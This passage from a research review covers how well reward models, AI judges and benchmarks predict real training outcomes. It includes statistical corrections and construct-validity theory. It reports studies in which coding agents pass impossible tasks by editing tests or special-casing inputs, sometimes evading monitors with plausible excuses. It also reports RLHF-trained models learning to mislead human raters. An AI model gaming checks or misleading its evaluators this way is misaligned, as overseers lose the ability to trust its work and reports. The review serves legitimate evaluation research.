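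Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. The mismatch can be small, since Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

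The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from three Llama-based reward models and two with different training requests. The gap persisted when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, but they didn't establish what causes it. They left out reward models that split text into tokens differently from Tulu, because these are harder to use in PPO. They report the best checkpoint from each training run, which hides any later decline from overoptimisation.

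Other benchmarks would not have been a better guide to choosing a reward model. Across these 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench and three other tests correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98. The three highest scores on the original RewardBench also went to the Llama-based models.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a developer's report on training its own reasoning models, also found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily produce better results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Size was a better predictor, and the largest reward model gave the best results. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, whereas with a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length was much more stable.

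### Benchmarks validated by their own makers

A general benchmark may predict training results poorly because it doesn't test what the task requires. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark that tests knowledge of ten cultures, each in its own language. They used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, then tested the policies on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge.

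CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in training results (a correlation of at least 0.77). M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench, explained less than 10%. In a test with 20 reward models, CARB also predicted best-of-16 results better than M-RewardBench did.

It makes sense that a test of cultural knowledge predicts cultural knowledge better than a translated general test does, but the result doesn't show that CARB would predict results on other tasks better. GPT-4o also helped write CARB's requests and graded two of the three outcome tests, so some of the agreement may come from GPT-4o's biases. But the correlation was strong even though the reward models had various base models, so it's unclear how general the mismatch problem in the RewardBench 2 experiment is.

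Test scores may also predict training results poorly because a reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to write bullet points.

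Lai and colleagues trained policies with two reward models that had almost the same accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, RRM-32B scored 74.7% and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, and they were within a point of each other on two other tests. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward rose steadily.

The researchers then had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, write a reference reason for each correct choice and judge whether the reward model's reason matched it. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Their "fidelity score" counts only the correct choices with a matching reason:

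fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct choices with a mismatched reason)

This gives 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% for RRM-32B and 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across all the reward models they trained policies on, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the policy's average performance, while fidelity had a correlation of 0.947. The other two tests gave similar results.

The correlations use only seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for most of the difference between accuracy and fidelity. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Lai and colleagues had trained two of the remaining six models to give matching reasons, and these produced the two best policies. Fidelity did detect a failure that accuracy missed, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it would do so. Fidelity also depends on how Gemini 3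 Pro judges reasons, although the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

The training results are better evidence that reasons matter. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct choices raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it for both correct choices and matching reasons raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. Policies trained on the first reward model averaged 59.4 on eight benchmarks, while those trained on the second averaged 61.7.

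The evidence for the benchmark in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is much weaker. Each of its 2,830 items pairs an answer that meets a particular user's needs with a well-written answer that ignores them. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their accuracy on these items, then compared that ranking with the ranking of the policies that resulted from using each one with a small language model (0.5 billion parameters). The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

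They conclude that the benchmark is a faithful predictor of training results because two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But a random ordering of six models would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark did correctly identify the best reward model, but the least accurate one, which was close to chance on questions about the arts, produced the second-best policy under both methods.

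Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, which they measured on hundreds of items, but these intervals don't make the comparison of six reward models any more certain. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and on questions about the arts, four of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained one. The ranking of the policies may partly reflect which training runs broke down.

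### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, which matters in training. Razin and colleagues explain why, and their simplest case shows how it works. Suppose the policy stores a number z(y) for each answer y and gives the answer with a probability proportional to e^z(y). With small training steps and exact gradients, each number changes at the rate

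dz(y)/dt = π(y) × (R̂(y) − J-hat)

As in exponential tilting, scoring above the current average helps an answer, but here common answers change faster than rare ones. The true reward then changes at the rate

dJ/dt = Σ π(y)² × (R(y) − J) × (R̂(y) − J-hat)

If the policy's common answers all have nearly the same proxy reward, the last factor is close to zero for each of them, so training hardly changes the policy.

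Suppose a new reward model scores good, plain and padded answers in the three-answer example at 1.0, 0.99 and 0. Unlike the original reward model, it ranks every pair correctly. But when training starts from the base policy, true reward initially rises at a rate of 0.021 with the original model and 0.00012 with the new one, which is about 170 times slower. This is because the new model gives nearly the same score to good and plain answers, which together make up 99% of what the policy writes.

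Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which helps explain why accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than it predicts the results of training.

Their main theorem concerns reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own answers to a request. If V is the average of this variance over the training requests, the time needed for a given gain in true reward grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3) as V shrinks. Cutting V to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the variance, so the variances of different reward models are comparable only when their scores are on a common scale.

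Variance can also make a reward model look better than it is. The new reward model has a variance of 0.0098, compared with 0.0357 for the original, and this difference is much smaller than the one in speed. Nearly all of the new model's variance comes from the rare padded answers.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true rewards without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate. Training on this proxy raised true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on some proxies raised true reward more than training on the true reward did,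 although with those proxies it levelled off sooner and could later fall.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly a result of the design, because one of the six proxies was built to be accurate and slow. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by this accuracy, so we can't tell from them which property mattered. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

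The proxies' accuracy depended heavily on where the test answers came from. Of the five, the proxy trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate on other models' answers (76%) but the least accurate on the policy's own (59%). A public benchmark, which uses other models' answers, would have ranked this proxy first.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised proxy reward the most, but because it was inaccurate, true reward didn't rise the most. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking could have been right for all of them.

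### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that some errors do no harm in training and others speed it up.

A wrong score is usually benign if it is still below the policy's average, because training makes the answer less likely anyway. The exception is when the answer is actually one of the best. Errors on very rare answers are also benign for a limited amount of training, because training weights each answer by its probability. In the three-answer example, z initially rises at a rate of 0.082 for good answers and only 0.005 for padded ones, even though padded answers have the higher score. Under the equation above, true reward reaches about 0.99 before padded answers begin to replace good ones, compared with a peak of 0.89 under best-of-n. Padded answers still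 become dominant if training goes on long enough.

The beneficial error is giving a mediocre answer a low score. In one of their experiments, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy initially gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. Training on the true reward then raises z at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer soon crowds out the best one. Once the average reward is close to 0.8, training almost stops because the best answer is both rare and only slightly above average.

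If the proxy instead scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer is above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that raising the probability of one answer doesn't directly make any other more likely. In a real language model, the probabilities of similar answers tend to rise together, so a mediocre answer that resembles the best one may not slow training.

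Errors in a proxy reward can be harmful without causing reward hacking. If a bad answer is common and the proxy gives it a middling score, the policy can get stuck on it even though the proxy ranks the best answer first. Reward distances such as STARC don't measure this effect because they compare how rewards rank policies, not how quickly training finds good ones.

The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a language model on requests with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was initially much easier for the model, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding only responses that met both constraints could teach it both. But in some other cases partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed, so initial difficulty isn't the only factor.

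They also used the theory to modify ranking accuracy. Their "harm-aware" version counts an item as correct if every rejected answer scores below either the chosen answer or the policy's average proxy reward for that request, so errors that training would probably correct anyway do not count against the reward model. Calculating it requires sampling some answers from the policy, which takes far less compute than a training run.

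They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, training each combination three times. Another reward model served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware score usually lost less true reward. Harm-aware accuracy also did better with other requests, with a different true reward and with a GPT model as the judge. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

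Even so, the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy in the main experiment and was sometimes negative. Shang and colleagues conclude that adjusting ranking accuracy may not be enough.

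## What can stand in for a target that cannot be observed?

The experiments described so far compare a proxy with a "true reward", but in most of them the true reward was itself a stand-in, such as another model's score or a set of human ratings. Some stand-in is unavoidable, because nobody can calculate the gap from the proxy alone. In the three-answer example, nobody could tell from even a million proxy scores whether padded answers are excellent or worthless. Rescaling the scores or converting them to percentiles doesn't help, because it adds no information.

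A developer therefore needs an independent measurement of the target, as Ulurmak and Kurban noted. Independence is a matter of degree. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons will probably repeat many of the first model's errors, even though it isn't a transformation of the first. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that they are independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reason independently, because they saw the same leaked benchmark, or because they share parts of their training.

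| Stand-in | Cost | Noise | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model | Low | None, if its scores are fixed | Repeats the gold model's own mistakes |
| Expert or user ratings | High | High | People miss subtle errors and can be persuaded |
| Hidden tests | High to write, low to run | Low | Cover only what their writers thought of |
| Tasks with no honest solution | Low, if adapted from a benchmark | Low | Measure exploitation only |

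### Gold reward models and human ratings

Scores from a model cost far less than human ratings. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) estimates that having a frontier model judge a record of about 10,000 tokens costs roughly one cent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people $1.50 to $3 to judge an answer about a long passage and $1 to $9 to judge a program.

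A gold-model experiment measures how well the proxy reproduces the gold model. If both models overrate padded answers, their rewards rise together and the experiment shows no gap. Gao and colleagues also used the same architecture for the gold model and the proxies, and trained the proxies on labels without noise. These choices probably make a gold model easier to imitate than people are. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by using a gold model from the Llama family, proxies from the Qwen family and, in some runs, noisy labels.

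Human ratings are closer to what developers care about, but optimisation can make them less accurate. Wen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions and write programs, then gave people three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. The researchers determined correctness separately, using annotators without time limits for the answers and full sets of tests for the programs. After training, the share of programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of answers rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

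A team that treated these ratings as the target would have concluded that training worked. But the raters had limited time, and experts with a whole day for each answer would presumably catch more of the errors. For many tasks, ratings from such experts are the best stand-in for the target, but they cost too much to collect at scale.

### Hidden tests beside visible ones

For code, a developer can show an agent some of the tests and hide the rest. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. In a database task, for example, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a hidden one might join them, group the rows and filter the result. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the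 hidden pass rate.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two averaged 43 to 48 percentage points with Claude Code, one of the agents tested. Large gaps were more common on larger tasks, and the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

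A positive gap isn't necessarily the result of reward hacking, although Zhao and colleagues interpret it that way. The hidden tests are harder, so an unfinished database built without any hacking could pass every visible test and still fail when features have to work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if this explanation were right. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of hacking. The gap is still a useful measure of how far the visible tests overstate the software's quality, whether or not the agent was hacking.

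In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 problems with clear specifications and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten). Because the hidden tests were chosen at random, they were no harder on average than the visible ones. Nine submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers judged four of the nine to be legitimate attempts, and each of those four had failed only one hidden test. Random splitting also can't catch a shortcut that works on the whole set of tests. Three programs passed every test this way, including the hidden ones, without solving the problem in general.

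*Countdown-Code* divides the number of confirmed cheats by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. If it divided by all solutions, a model too weak to pass any visible test would appear perfectly honest.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids having to judge individual solutions. It changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. Agents are instructed to follow the specification, so an honest agent should pass 0% of the tasks. Any pass means the agent has violated the specification, for example by editing the tests or treating the tested inputs as special cases.

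One version of each task changes the expected result of a single test. Another adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both. A language model wrote the changes. For the 349 tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers checked that both the original correct edit and an empty edit failed the new tests. This check removed 8.8% of the single-test changes and 3.4% of the contradictions. They could not run it on the 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems, because they had no standard solutions for them.

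On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the single-test versions and 54% of the contradictory ones. On LiveCodeBench it passed only 2.9% of the single-test versions. The contradictory versions are the cleaner measure because descriptions of real software issues can be vague, and an agent may sometimes take a single changed test as a clarification of what the user wants.

The cheating rate also depends heavily on the instructions. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loosely worded prompt but 1% under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero on the SWE-bench tasks, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. The benchmark therefore measures how a model behaves in a particular setting. Its rates can't be subtracted from an ordinary SWE-bench score, because a model that cheats when no honest solution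 exists may well solve the problem honestly when one does.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) instead plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that agents can also complete honestly. In their native agent software, GPT-5.4 hacked the reward in 51% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71%. These tasks are closer to ordinary work, but AI judges had to decide which runs counted as hacking, so the measured rates depend on the judges' accuracy.

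Impossible tasks can test how well AI monitors detect cheating, because an agent can pass them only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Some of the agents that the monitors missed had given a plausible excuse, such as compatibility with older software.

### Correcting for unreliable measurements

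Noise in either measure lowers the correlation between a proxy and a stand-in. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that would repeat if someone took the measurement again. Researchers often estimate it from the correlation between two repetitions. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of proxy × reliability of stand-in)

If two measures have an observed correlation of 0.50 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.50 / √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.67. The correction works because independent noise increases each measure's variance but not their covariance.

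The corrected value describes a proxy without noise, which the developer may not have. If the developer will use the proxy as it is, the estimate should be corrected only for noise in the stand-in. With a reliability of 0.7 for the stand-in, that gives 0.50 / √0.7, or about 0.60. Errors in the estimated reliabilities can also push a corrected value above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

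Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose 30% of the variation in a reward model's scores comes from the target, 40% from a bias toward long answers and 30% from noise. An AI judge's scores have the same mix and the same length bias, but independent noise. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.70, and each has a reliability of 0.70, so the corrected correlation is 1.00. This makes the reward model look perfect, but its correlation with the target would be only 0.65 even without noise. The formula counts the length bias as part of what both measure correctly because the bias repeats every time.

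Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is an example of this. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.63, which we can use as the reliability of a single rating. The ratings correlated at 0.59 with the proxy used in training, which checked whether a program passed the two simplest tests, and at 0.49 with actual correctness. Both automatic checks give the same result every time, so only the ratings need correcting for noise, which raises the correlations to 0.74 and 0.62. Averaging ratings from more people would remove noise, but the average would still correlate more strongly with the flawed proxy than with correctness.

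AI judges can produce the same false reassurance. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of models' behaviour agreed with the models' self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same samples did not. Using only AI judges would have appeared to validate the self-descriptions. The judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated more strongly with response length (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44).

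Rerunning one judge measures the wrong kind of reliability for many purposes, because a judge can be almost perfectly consistent with itself and still disagree with others. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. The average rank correlation between models was only 0.52, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for a measure that required counting specific words. Differences between calls that appeared in all the models' scores explained, on average, 34% of the variation. Averaging the seven models' scores gave a reliability of at least 0.80 on ten measures for ranking the calls, but on only five for the level of the scores.

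### Errors that AI judges share

As with reward models, averaging helps only with errors that differ from one judge to another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer was the majority label from 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

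k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Panels of ten people were equivalent to roughly 4 to 6. On answer pairs from RewardBench, which have fixed reference choices, the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

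Models also share errors on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better judges won't necessarily be more independent.

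*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison is weaker evidence of shared faults because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, and because the figures for people come from separate research.

How much does this correlation matter when one model checks another? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the probability that both accept a false claim as

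p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' probabilities of accepting a false claim and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If these probabilities are 10% and 5%, independent models both accept 0.5% of false claims. With ρ = 0.3, they both accept about 2.5%, which is five times as many.

Choosing models from different families, a common remedy, helped little in tests of 15 open models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, it lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered more.

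Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without any labels. They ask each model about pairs of claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", exactly one of which is true. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. Logic supplies the second measurement that the identification problem requires. But the method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one.

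*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) is more encouraging about bias between families. With a fixed rubric, judges' scores differed by 0.021 on average within a family and 0.039 across families, and neither family favoured its own answers. A rubric can evidently make judges consistent. But we'd also expect small differences if the judges shared their errors, so the result doesn't show that the scores are right.

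### Correcting many cheap scores with a few labels

A small set of trusted labels can correct a bias that judges share, even when adding more judges would not. In simulations, *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) found that a few hundred human labels were enough to correct 20 judges with a common bias, except when the judges were both nearly identical and poorly aligned with people.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method that makes no assumptions about how accurate the proxy scores are. Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and people label a random 200 answers from the same source. The judge passes 78% of the 200 and people pass 60%, so the judge's pass rate is 18 points too high. Subtracting 18 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

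The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(s²/n + v/N)

where n is the number of labelled answers, N is the number of other answers, s² is the variance of the judge's verdict minus the human one, and v is the variance of the judge's verdicts. With 10,000 judged answers, almost all the uncertainty comes from s²/n. The percentages above don't determine s², because it depends on how often the judge and people disagree in each direction:

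| | Judge is only too generous | Judge errs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, people fail | 36 of 200 | 56 of 200 |
| Judge fails, people pass | 0 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Corrected estimate | 62% ± 5.4 | 62% ± 8.2 |
| Human labels alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 60% ± 6.8 |

In the first case, the judge's scores are worth about 118 extra human labels. In the second, using them makes the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this loss of precision by giving the judge's scores a weight λ, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. The estimate becomes 60% + λ(80% − 78%). In the second case, λ is about 0.18 and the estimate is 60.4% ± 6.7, almost the same as without the judge.

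Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that such a correction can at most halve the number of labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

The interval is valid only if the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same distribution. Labelling the 200 answers with the highest scores, for example, would bias the correction. The judge must also be developed without using these data, because tuning it on the 200 labelled answers would make it look more accurate than it is on other answers.

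Further optimisation breaks the first of these conditions. Suppose the developer trains the policy against the judge until the judge passes 90% of new answers, while people would pass only 55%. Subtracting the old 18 points gives 72%, an apparent improvement of 10 points when quality has fallen by 7. The old interval does not account for this error, because it covers only random variation in answers from the old policy.

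Errors of this kind occur even between two existing models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. That correction divides by the share of right answers the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. For Gemma this difference was only 0.09, so a small mismatch in error rates produced a large error in the result. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true value.

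A developer therefore needs a new random sample of labels after each substantial round of optimisation. At the prices above, 200 program ratings would cost at most $1,800, compared with about $100 for 10,000 judge calls. New labels correct the judge's errors but not the raters' errors. If training makes wrong answers more persuasive, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, the interval will estimate how often people approve of the answers, which may be far from how often the answers are right. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) tries to measure how much a reference set shares the judges' errors, but every real panel it tested failed the preliminary check that its method requires.

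## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

We can use a few trusted labels to correct a judge's verdicts on answers, but we can't use them to check whether a high score on GSM8K reflects mathematical reasoning. There is no separate, universally accepted measure of mathematical reasoning to compare the score with. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, so they compare a test with many other imperfect measures.

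### A network of expected relations

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the theory behind this approach. A construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from its expected relations with other constructs and with things people can observe, not from a single defining measurement. Cronbach and Meehl call this set of relations a nomological network. To find out whether a score measures the construct, researchers test whether these relations hold.

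In their invented example, a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The score also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition should be related to vocational aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

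We can also use the network to set bounds on how much of a score comes from the construct. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity test is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, at least 36% is probably relevant. The second bound is less certain, because the test and the task might share something irrelevant.

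An expected correlation that fails to appear is harder to interpret. When two tests that should agree don't, either test could be at fault, or they might not measure the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl point out that we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

### Agreement across methods

Two multiple-choice tests may also agree because both reward skill at eliminating wrong options, rather than because they measure the same ability. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method. It recommends measuring several traits by several methods and calculating the correlation between every pair of measurements.

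Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, which is evidence of convergent validity. Three further conditions provide evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the test measures something distinct. The same-trait correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. The pattern of relations between traits should also be similar whichever methods researchers use.

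Campbell and Fiske apply these conditions to a 1936 study of a social intelligence test by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. They treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as three methods of measuring two traits, social intelligence and mental alertness:

| | Social, memory | Alertness, memory | Social, comprehension | Alertness, comprehension | Social, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alertness, memory | 0.31 | | | | |
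| Social, comprehension | 0.30 | 0.31 | | | |
| Alertness, comprehension | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.48 | | |
| Social, vocabulary | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 | |
| Alertness, vocabulary | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The three measures of social intelligence correlate with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, an average of 0.28. Measures that share neither trait nor method have a higher average correlation, 0.33, so these correlations don't support social intelligence as a separate trait. The measures of mental alertness correlate more strongly with one another, at an average of 0.48. Different traits measured by the same method have an average correlation of 0.42, so the method has a large effect on the scores.

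The three positive correlations for social intelligence look bad only when compared with the other twelve. Someone who saw just those three might have taken them as modest support for the test.

What counts as a trait depends on the purpose. Campbell and Fiske also rearrange the table so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary are the traits, and social and abstract content are the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then show some validity, but memory doesn't.

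### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed how developers justify their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences, then used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 522 candidates. From these, 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced new or substantially modified benchmarks.

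Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark measures, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Harmlessness, for example, has many possible definitions, so two harmlessness benchmarks could give different results without either being faulty.

Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar phenomenon, which is the minimum needed to check for convergence. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly subjective. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

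Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A model that gets 70% of 500 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points, so a two-point lead over another model may be due to chance.

Adding more questions would narrow the interval but wouldn't show that the benchmark measures the right thing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) argues that benchmark developers mostly try to represent an ability by collecting many questions, whereas designers of human tests start with a precise definition and write fewer questions to fit it. An ability such as mathematical reasoning can appear in endlessly many situations, so even a huge set of questions can systematically leave something out. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators.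 Its writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, sampling 1,000 questions from each of the larger ones. The benchmarks covered four capability concepts (knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests.

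Benchmark papers describe their targets inconsistently, so the researchers first had to decide which benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. They took a short phrase from the paper that introduced each benchmark and grouped similar phrases under an "assigned concept". For example, one paper described its target as "safety discrimination capabilities" and another called its benchmark a "content safety dataset", so they put both under "safety detection". For benchmarks from HELM, an earlier collection, they used HELM's categories where it had them.

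They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and another four because the required answer format had distorted the results. Then they ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings.

Scores on benchmarks for the same capability generally correlated, but scores on benchmarks for the same safety concept often didn't. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. The capability benchmarks also distinguished poorly between capabilities. Scores on a reasoning benchmark often correlated as strongly with scores on a knowledge benchmark as with scores on another reasoning benchmark, and only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities.

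Rankings use only the total scores, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual questions. They used a simple item response model, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

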